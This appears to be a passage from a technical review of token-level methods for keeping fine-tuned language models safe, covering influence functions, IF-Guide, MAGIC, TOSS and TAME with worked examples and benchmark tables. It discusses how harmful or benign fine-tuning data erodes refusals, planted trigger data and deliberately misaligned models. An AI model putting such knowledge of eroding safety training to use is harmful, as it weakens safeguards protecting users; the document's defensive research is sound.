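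Removing an example $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, so the estimate predicts that the loss on the unsafe answer would be $I(z)/N$ higher without $z$. If $H$ is the identity matrix, the score is the plain dot product that many gradient screens use.

The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum, but fine-tuning rarely reaches one. Away from a minimum, $H$ can have negative curvature or no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace it with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature and $\lambda$ is a positive number that guarantees an inverse. The score now estimates how the final weights would shift if $z$ counted more in the training loss, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the weights.

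Even this matrix is far too large to write down. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 layer, it would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent of each other. It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along each direction. The order of the calculation also saves a lot of work. They first compute

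$$v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z')$$

and then take the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of each training example. The curvature enters only once per target, however many training examples there are.

### Splitting the score

The loss on a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The score therefore splits in the same way:

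$$I(z) = v^\top \nabla L(z) = \sum_t v^\top \nabla \ell_t$$

For example, a model might have two weights, identity curvature and a target gradient of (1, 0.5). The training answer is "Yes but carefully", counted as three tokens for simplicity.

| Token | Gradient of its loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | 2 |
| but | (−1, 1) | −0.5 |
| carefully | (0, −1) | −0.5 |
| Whole answer | (1, 0) | 1 |

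A screen that ranks whole examples would give this one a score of 1 and might delete it. Masking only "Yes" removes a score of 2 and leaves a total of −1. By this estimate, training on the remaining two tokens would make the unsafe answer less likely, and deleting the whole example would lose that benefit.

Curvature can change which tokens look harmful. Suppose the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The target direction $v$ is then (0.25, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.5), and the scores become 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. The token "but" now looks mildly harmful instead of mildly protective. A ranking of whole examples might still be accurate with a crude estimate of the curvature, because errors on different tokens can cancel in the sum, but a ranking of single tokens doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

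Tokens with very large gradients are another source of error. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) found that influence functions estimate the influence of such tokens poorly and may overestimate it. In the toy model with identity curvature, a rare word with gradient (10, −15) would score 2.5 and outrank "Yes", although its gradient is almost at right angles to the target's. Scaling every token's gradient to the same length would prevent this, but the token scores would no longer add up to the example's score.

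The division is exact only for the first-order estimate of the example's influence. If that estimate differs from the real effect of training, the tokens' shares add up to the wrong total. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly on most of their tests.

### A token's loss and a token's position

A second way to divide the same total is by position in the text, and it gives different answers. In a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over positions, $\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$, as in SimpleLoRIF. The term for position $t$ is not the contribution of the token there alone, because the model uses its internal state at each position when it predicts every later token, so $\delta_t$ also depends on the losses of later tokens. Grosse and colleagues warn that their own token-by-token pictures, which use this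 split, do not measure the influence of the token itself.

The two divisions are the row totals and column totals of the table below. Each row is the loss on one token of "Yes but carefully", and each column is a position through which the gradient of that loss passes. The row totals are the scores from the worked example. The individual entries are invented, and for simplicity the earlier positions in the prompt contribute nothing.

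| Loss on | Where the model predicts "Yes" | Where it predicts "but" | Where it predicts "carefully" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| but | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| carefully | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Loss masking removes a row. Someone who used the column totals instead of the row totals would mask "carefully", which has the highest column total, and keep "Yes". The model would then train on losses with a combined score of 1.5, so masking would make the example worse.

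Grosse and colleagues describe how this could happen. Some attention heads might gather information about a whole sentence into its full stop, which would make the full stop seem highly influential even if erasing it had little effect. A picture coloured by position can also mislead, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. The picture highlights "President" when the influential prediction was the next token, "George". Grosse and colleagues got little insight from whether an individual token's influence was positive or negative, but the pictures helped them find the part of a long text that mattered.

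They also define a token's influence directly, as how the weights would change if that token were erased. A token is both something to predict and part of the context for later predictions, so they treat the two roles separately. They erase it as a prediction by setting its loss to zero, which is loss masking. To erase it as context, they set its input vector to zero, though they did not find this satisfying. For fine-tuning, the relevant score is $v^\top \nabla \ell_t$, the influence of the token's own loss.

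### Scoring every token with two forward passes

Computing $\nabla \ell_t$ separately for each token would be slow, since a 500-token answer has 500 gradients, each as large as the set of trainable weights. The score doesn't need the whole gradient, though, only its dot product with one fixed direction $v$. That dot product is a directional derivative, meaning the rate at which the token's loss changes as the weights move along $v$. One can approximate it by measuring the loss at two nearby points:

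$$v^\top \nabla \ell_t(\theta) \approx \frac{\ell_t(\theta + hv) - \ell_t(\theta - hv)}{2h}$$

A forward pass, in which the model reads the text and computes its predictions, gives the loss on every token in the response. Two forward passes, one at each set of weights, therefore score all the tokens without a backward pass. In the toy model with $h = 0.01$, the loss on "Yes" is 0.04 higher at the first set of weights than at the second, and the losses on "but" and "carefully" are each 0.01 lower. Dividing these differences by $2h = 0.02$ recovers the scores of 2, −0.5 and −0.5.

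This also makes the scores easier to interpret. Moving the weights along $-v$ makes the unsafe answers more likely, so a token that also becomes more likely has a positive score. Because the method measures $\ell_t$ itself, it gives the influence of the token's own loss and avoids the confusion with positions. The direction can come from a target set, or it can be the change in weights that an actual fine-tuning run produced.

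The step size $h$ must be small enough that the loss changes roughly linearly between the two points, but large enough that rounding doesn't hide the difference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the representable numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so a change of 0.01 in a loss of 2.3 could disappear. The forward passes used to measure this difference probably need higher precision than ordinary training.

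### IF-Guide

The most thorough test of token-level influence on unwanted behaviour concerns toxic language. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary influence functions, which hardly worked. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text, scored each training document by its influence on toxic text, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

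The team gives two reasons for the failure. Toxic sentences contain commas and words like "the", so documents full of ordinary text could score highly. A single score can also miss a few bad tokens in a long document, as with the fever answer.

To deal with the common words, they subtract a second target. They took prompts and continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard benchmark, and used a classifier called Detoxify to pick out about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic ones. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

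$$S_{ij} = (g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{safe}})^\top \tilde{H}^{-1} \nabla \ell_{ij}$$

where the two target gradients are averages of loss gradients and $\tilde{H}$ is the EK-FAC approximation. The subtraction does the same job as the safe anchors that He and colleagues used for refusals. As a formula, this is the influence of a token's own loss.

Taking only the top-scoring tokens didn't work well, so they added two rules. First, they kept only tokens in the top 1% of scores and ranked documents by both the number of these tokens and the sum of their scores, so that a document with one stray high score ranked low. Then they went down the list, selecting each high-scoring token and the token on either side, until they had 2% of the dataset. Since only 1% of tokens passed the threshold, at least half of the 20 million selected tokens were neighbours that fell below it.

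The results depend heavily on how many neighbouring tokens are included. On Pythia-410M, the share of prompts that led to toxic text was 43% without neighbours, 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. Coalson and colleagues suggest that toxicity spans several words and that a wider window catches too much benign text. Another possible explanation is that the scores are off by one token. If their software divides the gradient by position, as Grosse and colleagues did, the score for predicting a token would fall on the token before it, and a window of one would correct this. The paper doesn't test this, but the large effect of window size is a reason to check which of the two quantities any token-level software computes.

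During training, IF-Guide does more than mask the selected tokens. It penalises the model for predicting them:

$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, these tokens add nothing to the loss, which is ordinary loss masking. With $\lambda = 1$, the team's choice, each one pushes the weights in the opposite direction from normal training. Above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. This is not very surprising, because the model can reduce the penalty term without limit by making the selected tokens less and less likely.

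Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch, three from the Pythia family and one with the Llama-3.2-1B design. They compared IF-Guide with two filters, one that replaces documents containing banned words and one that replaces documents Detoxify rates as toxic. They also compared it with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a finished model to prefer the less toxic of two continuations, and RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic words during generation. Each model generated 25 short continuations per prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

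| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Word filter | 39.0 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 42.2 |
| Toxicity filter | 30.4 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| RAD | 9.4 | 11.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| IF-Guide | 5.4 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Combining IF-Guide with RAD brought the rates down to between 1.7% and 2.8%. RAD alone did better than IF-Guide on two other benchmarks, whose prompts are mostly harmless. IF-Guide also reduced fluency, slightly for Pythia-160M (perplexity rose from 25.8 to 26.8) and more for the Llama model (17.8 to 23.0).

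In an ablation on Pythia-410M, masking the loss on the selected tokens, with no penalty, lowered the toxic share from 57.5% to 26.3%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 8.5%. Masking alone did better than filtering out whole documents (33.4%) and left perplexity unchanged at 20.8. The refinements to the scoring were also needed, because applying the penalty to tokens chosen by plain influence scores, without the subtraction or the selection rules, still left the share at 43.4%.

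IF-Guide also worked on finished models. The team trained six of them, including Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, on up to 800 million more tokens with the penalty. The toxic share fell by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%. These runs removed toxicity that the models already had, whereas the goal for safety-trained models is to stop fine-tuning from adding harm.

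The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the team used Detoxify both to select the target examples and to score the results, although the prompts differed. A second classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, put the share for Pythia-1B at 56.3% without a defence and 23.0% with IF-Guide, a much smaller reduction than with Detoxify. The team reports no error bars because repeated training runs were beyond its budget.

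An experiment by Coalson and colleagues suggests that their IF-Guide model learned to recognise toxic continuations and avoid them, although they say that their models avoid learning toxic concepts in the first place. They found a direction in Pythia-1B's activations that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts. When they pushed the IF-Guide model's activations backwards along it, the model produced toxic text for every prompt. A penalty on specific tokens would teach a model to recognise and avoid toxic continuations, but masking would not, so the two interventions may differ in kind as well as in strength.

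The selected tokens depend partly on which model scores them. The selections of any two of the four models overlapped by 40% to 52%, far more than the 2% or so expected by chance, but roughly half the tokens still differed. Yet using one model's selection to train another changed the toxic share by at most 4.5 percentage points. Many different sets of tokens apparently work about equally well, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that it found *the* tokens responsible.

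IF-Guide's experiments measured toxicity rather than loss of refusals. The models were mostly plain text predictors with no safety training to lose, and they were tested on whether they would produce insults or threats within 20 tokens, so polite instructions for making a bomb would pass. Toxicity also tends to show in the words themselves, so the tokens that teach it often look toxic. Refusals can be damaged by harmless text, as when He and colleagues broke a model's refusals with ordinary lists. Harmful answers and refusals could replace toxic and non-toxic text in the same formula, but IF-Guide's results don't show how well it would then work.

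### Software for token scores

Tools for this kind of analysis have improved quickly. In 2024, *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*, by Lin, Long and colleagues, presented RapidIn, which compresses and stores the gradient of every training example, then searches for those that match a given output. A search took minutes, a speed-up of more than 6,000 times. Despite the paper's title, the code Lin released as *RapidIn* scores whole examples by default, with token scores optional. The supplied demonstration also uses planted data, mixing 5,000 examples that contain a hidden trigger into the 52,000 examples of Alpaca.

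Bergson, the open-source library that Jaburi and colleagues used to trace emergent misalignment, can store one gradient per token instead of one per sequence. Its trainer can also set the loss of chosen tokens to zero without changing the data order or the contents of each batch, so a retraining test can closely follow the definition of responsibility.

The library also includes MAGIC, a more accurate alternative to the influence function. MAGIC accounts for the whole training run, while an influence function uses only the final weights. According to Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* guide, the software saves checkpoints during fine-tuning, computes the gradient of the target loss at the end, and carries that gradient backwards through every training step. The result is the rate at which the target loss would change if an example, or a single token, had counted slightly more.

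MAGIC was much more accurate than EK-FAC, the approximation behind IF-Guide, in a test that *Bergson* reports. The developers fine-tuned the old model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times, and compared the predicted effects on 50 test items with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.26 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC's scores contain some real information but a lot of noise, which may be why IF-Guide needed so many extra rules to choose its tokens. The test used whole training examples, so it doesn't measure accuracy on single tokens.

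The same paper has a token-level case study on a different target, knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The developers took a 7-billion-parameter model whose original training data had left out most such material, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of hazardous texts. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a set of biosecurity questions, then retrained with the top 10% of tokens left out of the loss. The model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%. The high-scoring tokens clearly mattered more than random ones, but they were probably easier to find because the hazardous texts teach their subject directly.

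## Scoring tokens with a harmful model and a task model

Influence functions need gradients and an estimate of curvature. TOSS (token-level data selection for safe fine-tuning) replaces both with a comparison between two models. Li and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the safety-trained model on harmful answers and another on ordinary task data, then mask the tokens that the harmful copy predicts much better than the task copy. Once both copies are trained, scoring a dataset takes one forward pass through each. The method has produced large gains on data with openly harmful answers but much smaller gains on benign data.

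### Where the fine-tuned model moves

Li and colleagues designed the score after comparing a fine-tuned model with its safe original and with a harmful model. At each response token they computed

$$\Delta\mathrm{KL} = D_s - D_h$$

where $D_s$ is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the reference model, and $D_h$ is the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the harmful model. If $D_s$ is 1.2 and $D_h$ is 0.3, the difference is 0.9, and the fine-tuned model now predicts that token more like the harmful model than like its own safe original. As noted earlier, the largest differences were at the start of the response.

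This shows where the predictions changed, but not which training tokens changed them. All tokens update the same weights, so training on the twentieth token of one answer can alter how the model begins another. The five-token masking test, which improved safety but worsened performance on the intended task, is closer to causal evidence.

Masking the first five tokens of an answer can remove useful training signal from SlimOrca, the set of general instructions used for the intended task. One SlimOrca answer to a multiple-choice question begins "D: advise people about". With those five tokens masked, the model still learns to finish the sentence but no longer trains on picking D. A rule based on position treats that "D" in the same way as a "Sure" that opens a harmful answer, so Li and colleagues needed a score that depends on the token and its context.

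### Loss differences before TOSS

The idea of comparing losses under two models comes from research on efficient training. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) picks the examples whose loss under the current model most exceeds their loss under a second model, trained on held-out data. This skips examples the current model has already learned, which have a low loss under it, and mislabelled examples, which have a high loss under both models. The paper derives this rule as an approximation to choosing the example that would most reduce the loss on the held-out data.

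In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same difference to single tokens during pretraining. They had found that when a small model continued training on mathematical web pages, only 26% of tokens showed a notable fall in loss, while 51% had a low loss from the start. They therefore trained a scoring model on curated text and computed each token's excess loss, its loss under the model being trained minus its loss under the scoring model. Training only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics and science tests to 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 70% of tokens reached 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

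Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, brought the method to fine-tuning. They score each token by how much its loss falls between a base model and a version of it already trained on part of the data. They point out that one can use this score to judge the update by trusting the token, since a good update should make a good token more likely, or to judge the token by trusting the updated model. They chose the second. TOSS relies on a similar assumption in reverse, that a model trained on harmful answers is a good guide to harm. Whether it is used to judge the update or the token, the score measures how a change in the model affected the token's loss, whereas a token's responsibility depends on how training on it affects the model.

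Pang and colleagues also compared removing the same share of tokens from every example with ranking all the tokens in the dataset together, which lets the share removed vary from none to all of an example's tokens depending on its quality. Over seven benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 51.98 with ranking across the dataset, 51.46 with ranking within examples and 49.87 with training on every token. The averages for Mistral-7B, in the same order, were 55.20, 53.60 and 54.12. These gains from ranking across the dataset are modest, but the case for it is stronger in TOSS, because harmful tokens are likely to cluster in harmful examples.

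### The TOSS score

Li and colleagues train both scoring models with LoRA, starting from the reference model. The harmful model trains on a sample of the conversations in which Anthropic's testers tried to draw out bad behaviour. The task model trains on about 3% of OpenOrca, a large collection of general instructions and answers. The score of response token $t$ is

$$S_t = \ell_t(\theta_{\text{task}}) - \ell_t(\theta_{\text{harm}}) = \log \frac{p_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

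Suppose a training answer opens with "Sure", and the harmful model gives that token a probability of 0.40 while the task model gives it 0.05. The losses are 0.92 and 3.00, so the score is 2.08, which is the natural logarithm of the probability ratio, 8. A token scores zero if both models give it the same probability. If the "D" in the multiple-choice answer has a probability of 0.10 under the harmful model and 0.60 under the task model, it scores −1.79 and stays in the loss. The five-token rule would have excluded it.

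The team then ranks every response token in the dataset, masks the 10% with the highest scores, and fine-tunes the reference model on the rest.

Li and colleagues describe the score as the sum of a utility part and a safety part:

$$S_t = \big[\ell_t(\theta_{\text{task}}) - \ell_t(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big] + \big[\ell_t(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - \ell_t(\theta_{\text{harm}})\big]$$

If the reference model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02, its loss is 3.91 and the two parts are −0.92 and 3.00. If it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20, its loss is 1.61 and the parts are 1.39 and 0.69. The total is 2.08 in both cases because the reference model's loss cancels. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model, so a token with a loss of 3.91 will usually move the weights further than one with a loss of 1.61, but the score doesn't capture this difference.

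That is one sign that $S_t$ is a likelihood ratio and not a measured effect on training. It indicates whether a token, in its context, looks more like the harmful data or the task data. There is a special case in which the two quantities agree. If each scoring model had taken only one small gradient step from the reference model, with step sizes $\eta_h$ and $\eta_u$, then

$$S_t \approx \eta_h \, \nabla \ell_t \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - \eta_u \, \nabla \ell_t \cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

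where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{task}}$ are the average gradients on the two scoring datasets. A dot product is the same in both directions, so the amount by which harmful training lowers a token's loss also estimates the amount by which training on that token would lower the loss on harmful answers. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) relies on this kind of symmetry. Its method updates a model on a few test items and then uses forward passes to see how the loss on each training item changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, it detected leaked data with 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for an influence function.

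TOSS's scoring models take many steps, however, and the harmful one uses a learning rate ten times that of the task model. The approximation may still hold roughly, but nobody has checked it for these models. In *ssToken*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to earlier scores of this type because a crucial word and a piece of filler can have the same difference in loss. They combine a loss difference with a measure of how much each response token attends to the prompt, though they aim to improve task performance rather than safety.

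### Refining the harmful model

The harmful model limits the quality of the ranking, so Li and colleagues developed an iterative version called TOSS-Pro. It scores the dataset with the initial harmful model and works down the ranking from the top token, collecting the whole example that contains each token and skipping examples already collected. When it has a set number of examples, it adds them to the harmful training data, trains the harmful model further, and scores the dataset again. The final harmful model supplies the scores for the mask.

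On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one round of this refinement raised TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI from 87.54% to 91.13%, and a second raised it to 93.79%. Adding random examples instead of high-scoring ones gave 87.37%, so the choice of examples matters. Refining the task model in the same way gave 84.63%, and the team left it fixed.

The procedure is partly circular because the harmful model trains on some of the examples it later scores. It assigns higher probability to whatever it memorises, including any safe sentences in those examples. This does little damage when whole answers are harmful, but in a mixed response, one high-scoring token could put an otherwise sound answer into the harmful training data and raise the scores of all its tokens. Pang and colleagues saw a related problem in an iterative version of their method, where some benchmark scores improved with every round while the score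 on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 57.31 to 56.18.

### Results on mixed harmful and ordinary data

The main experiments use RedOrca, a dataset of 90,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs from SlimOrca and 22,000 harmful ones from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, built it to test their own defence, which selects whole examples. SEAL learns a weight for each example, and it looks for weights such that a model trained on the weighted dataset also predicts a separate safe dataset well:

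$$\min_\omega \; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\, \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Here $\sigma_i(\omega)$ is the weight of example $z_i$. The full algorithm trains two models, one on the weighted data and the safe data, and the other on the weighted data alone. An example loses weight if the first model fits it worse than the second, because this suggests a conflict with the safe data. So SEAL also uses a difference in loss, but for whole examples rather than tokens. To save computation, Shen and colleagues left out the second model in their experiments, so an example loses weight there simply for having a high loss under the first model.

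Li and colleagues compared TOSS with SEAL and three other methods. Random masking removes a random 10% of response tokens from the loss. SafeInstr adds a few harmful requests with safe answers to the training data. DSIR keeps the examples whose short word sequences most resemble those of a trusted dataset. The table gives results on HEx-PHI. Win rates compare each model with an ordinary fine-tune on all of RedOrca, attack success is measured by keyword matching, and harmfulness is a language model's average rating from 1 to 5.

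| Method | Llama-3-8B win rate (%) | Attack success (%) | Harmfulness | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | Attack success (%) | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 50 | 86.96 | 4.18 | 50 | 87.57 | 2.74 |
| Random masking | 65.03 | 82.72 | 3.52 | 49.16 | 87.27 | 2.63 |
| SafeInstr | 64.63 | 73.33 | 4.04 | 51.34 | 83.03 | 2.66 |
| DSIR | 60.83 | 73.03 | 4.37 | 56.99 | 76.36 | 3.01 |
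| SEAL | 68.83 | 73.93 | 3.02 | 50.33 | 82.42 | 2.88 |
| TOSS | 87.54 | 54.54 | 2.72 | 69.90 | 58.78 | 2.43 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.79 | 43.63 | 2.09 | 74.43 | 59.09 | 2.06 |

TOSS outperformed every earlier method on all three measures and both models. It also improved the model's ordinary answers, with a win rate of 68.37% on SlimOrca for Llama-3, compared with 57.41% for SEAL. This is probably because the standard fine-tune had also learned the poor answers in the red-teaming conversations. In a direct comparison with the SEAL model on HEx-PHI, TOSS won 78.28% of the comparisons.

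The advantage was even larger on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful pairs, where TOSS had a win rate of 93.18% against the ordinary fine-tune, compared with 53.04% for SEAL. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 62.97% with TOSS, 60.62% with SEAL and 58.59% with no defence. A mask computed for the 8-billion-parameter Llama can also work for smaller models with the same tokenizer, though less well. With this mask, the win rate on HEx-PHI was 69.87% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 66.89% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

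These results are good, but the problem is fairly easy. The harmful model was trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data, which also supplied the harmful part of RedOrca, and the task model was trained on the same family of data as the ordinary part. A score could therefore do well just by telling the two sources apart. To test wider use, the team left privacy violations out of the harmful model's training and added examples of them, from another dataset, to the data to be cleaned. TOSS still had a win rate of 90.80% on HEx-PHI. This is encouraging, but the figure covers all the benchmark's harm categories, most of which were in the harmful model's training data, so it doesn't show how well TOSS handles privacy violations in particular.

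### Global ranking and single tokens

The team ran two further tests to see which features of TOSS the gains depend on. In one, they masked the same share of tokens in every example instead of ranking tokens across the whole dataset, and safety was much worse. Global ranking had masked a far larger share of tokens in harmful examples than in benign ones, many of which lost almost none. Masking a fixed share per example therefore leaves harmful tokens in the harmful examples and removes useful tokens from the benign ones.

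In the other test, Li and colleagues averaged the token scores in each example and removed the highest-scoring examples. This also worked substantially worse than masking tokens, which they take as evidence that finer selection gives a better trade-off.

The amount removed could explain some of this difference. RedOrca has 112,000 examples, so removing 10% takes out 11,200, and even a perfect ranking would leave 10,800 of the 22,000 harmful ones. Masking 10% of tokens may reach much more of the harmful text if harmful answers are short. If harmful answers averaged 50 tokens and ordinary ones 150, for example, the harmful answers would contain 1.1 million of the 14.6 million tokens, and a 10% mask could cover them all.

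Other results weaken this explanation without ruling it out. TOSS beat SEAL at every removal rate the team tried. Shen and colleagues removed 20% of the examples and reported a win rate of 69.29% for SEAL on Llama-3, about the same as the 68.83% that Li and colleagues found. However, mask size does seem to matter for TOSS. When harmful examples made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the data, its win rate was between 69% and 70%, and its lead over SEAL was only 4 to 10 points.

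### The gain from random masking

Random masking leaves about 90% of the loss on harmful answers in place, so it should change very little. On Llama-3 it won 65.03% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, almost as many as SEAL. The benchmark has 330 requests, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points around 50%, so the choice of requests alone can't explain a gain of 15 points. Differences between training runs might explain it, but Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. On Llama-2, random masking won 49.16% of the comparisons and made no difference.

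The absolute measures suggest that the gain on Llama-3 was smaller than it looks. Attack success fell by only 4.2 points, while the average harmfulness rating fell from 4.18 to 3.52. Perhaps the model complied almost as often but gave less dangerous answers. Such differences can produce a large lead in win rate, because the judge must pick a winner even when the two answers are similar. In an example Shen and colleagues use to explain the measure, two models decline the same hacking request, and the judge prefers the one that doesn't go on to mention online tutorials.

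Training less can also raise a safety win rate. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral, on a random 20% of RedOrca, its safety win rate was 15.2 points higher than with the full dataset. Selecting 20% with SEAL gave gains of 14.2 and 14.5 points, depending on the model used for selection. The random subset was not filtered for safety and had about the same proportion of harmful examples as the full dataset. But the model took about a fifth as many training steps, so it presumably stayed closer to its safe starting point. Random masking of tokens doesn't reduce the number of steps, so shorter training explains little of the result on Llama-3.

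A fair test of a selection method compares it with removing the same amount of data at random. Measured this way, SEAL's gain on Llama-3 falls from 18.8 points to 3.8. TOSS still beats random masking by 22.5 points on Llama-3 and 20.7 on Llama-2. The lead is similar on both models even though one gained nothing from random masking, which is good evidence that the scores identify tokens that affect safety.

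### How much harm remains

Despite a win rate of 93.79%, TOSS-Pro still had an attack success rate of 43.63% on HEx-PHI, compared with 54.54% for TOSS. On harmful requests from another Anthropic dataset, the rates were 76.56% for TOSS-Pro and 78.90% for TOSS. In the privacy test, TOSS lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 87.57% to 53.03%. On Llama-2, TOSS-Pro won more HEx-PHI comparisons than TOSS but did not lower attack success on that benchmark. On the other Anthropic dataset, attack success fell from 66.40% with TOSS to 61.87% with TOSS-Pro.

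Keyword matching probably overstates these rates, since it tends to count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. In some published samples, the TOSS and TOSS-Pro models turn down a request in the tone of a nursery teacher and suggest healthy snacks instead, which a keyword list could easily fail to recognise as a refusal. The harmfulness ratings avoid this problem, but they do not always match the other measures. DSIR won 60.83% of comparisons on Llama-3 and lowered attack success, yet its answers had a worse average harmfulness rating than the undefended model's.

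The absolute results also leave out the reference model, so they don't show how much of the fine-tuning damage TOSS prevented. The TOSS model and the ordinary fine-tune each unnecessarily refused about 1% of ordinary SlimOrca questions, but these questions are a weak test of whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Weak scoring models and benign data

TOSS depends heavily on the quality of its harmful model. Li and colleagues trained three versions for Llama-2, using 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples. Their win rates on HEx-PHI were about 69%, 55.96% and 43.81%, so using the 500-example version was less safe than using no defence. One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that a harmful model with so little training still resembles the reference model and gives refusals a high probability. Its highest-ranked tokens might then include cautious ones,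 and masking those would remove protection.

Two rounds of refinement largely solved the problem. Starting from the same three models, TOSS-Pro reached 74.43%, 74.11% and 73.87%. But about one in five RedOrca examples is openly harmful, so even a poor ranking can include plenty of harmful examples near the top to improve the harmful model. With a dataset that has no harmful answers, refinement would add benign examples to the harmful model's training data. Li and colleagues report no results for TOSS-Pro on benign data.

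They tested TOSS on Llama-3 with a dataset that combined the 90,000 SlimOrca examples, 400 benign examples that give the model a new identity (similar to the obedient-agent conversations), and benign examples that He and colleagues had found to weaken refusals. On HEx-PHI, TOSS had a win rate of 55.75% and SEAL had 55.57%, a difference of less than one answer in 330. TOSS did better than SEAL on Anthropic's harmful requests (57.55% against 51.82%) and on SlimOrca (60.57% against 52.38%).

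The comparison has no random-masking baseline. Random masking gained 15 points on the same model and benchmark in the main experiment, so a gain of under six points is weak evidence that TOSS identified the tokens that eroded safety. The evidence for SEAL on benign data is no stronger. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on OpenOrca, SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 52.58%, compared with 53.48% for removing random examples.

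The score may miss tokens in benign data that erode safety, because a token scores highly only if it is much more probable under the harmful model than under the task model. Lists were common among the benign examples that He and colleagues found to weaken refusals, and many lists open with "1.", which is also common in good task data. If the harmful model gives that token a probability of 0.20 and the task model gives it 0.30, its score is −0.41 and it stays in the loss, but training on it can still make the model less likely to open with a refusal.

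## Scoring tokens by what a finished fine-tune learned

TOSS needs a specially trained harmful model before it can score a dataset. If a fine-tune has already gone wrong, the damaged model can be used instead, as Masud and Parvez do in TAME (token attribution and masking for emergent misalignment). They find the response tokens that fine-tuning made much more probable, then train a fresh model with no loss on those tokens. The fresh model showed almost no emergent misalignment, but it also learned less from the data, and the two effects are hard to separate.

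### Scaling the update

Edward Turner and colleagues released several deliberately misaligned models together with their training data. Masud and Parvez used one of these, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with a LoRA adapter trained on 7,049 medical questions paired with fluent but incorrect answers. They set aside 200 examples for testing and scored the 409,330 response tokens in the other 6,849.

One can add any fraction of the LoRA update $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta_0$:

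$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda \, \Delta\theta$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the damaged one. Masud and Parvez run each training answer through the model at $\lambda = 0$, 0.25 and 1. Writing $\ell_t(\lambda)$ for the loss on token $t$, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{local}} = \frac{\ell_t(0) - \ell_t(0.25)}{0.25} \qquad s_{\text{total}} = \ell_t(0) - \ell_t(1)$$

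Suppose the word "completely" in a training answer has a probability of 0.02 under the original model, 0.04 with a quarter of the update and 0.30 with all of it. The losses are 3.91, 3.22 and 1.20, so the local score is about 2.8 and the total score about 2.7. If the full update raises the probability of "insulin" from 0.60 to 0.66, its total score is only 0.10.

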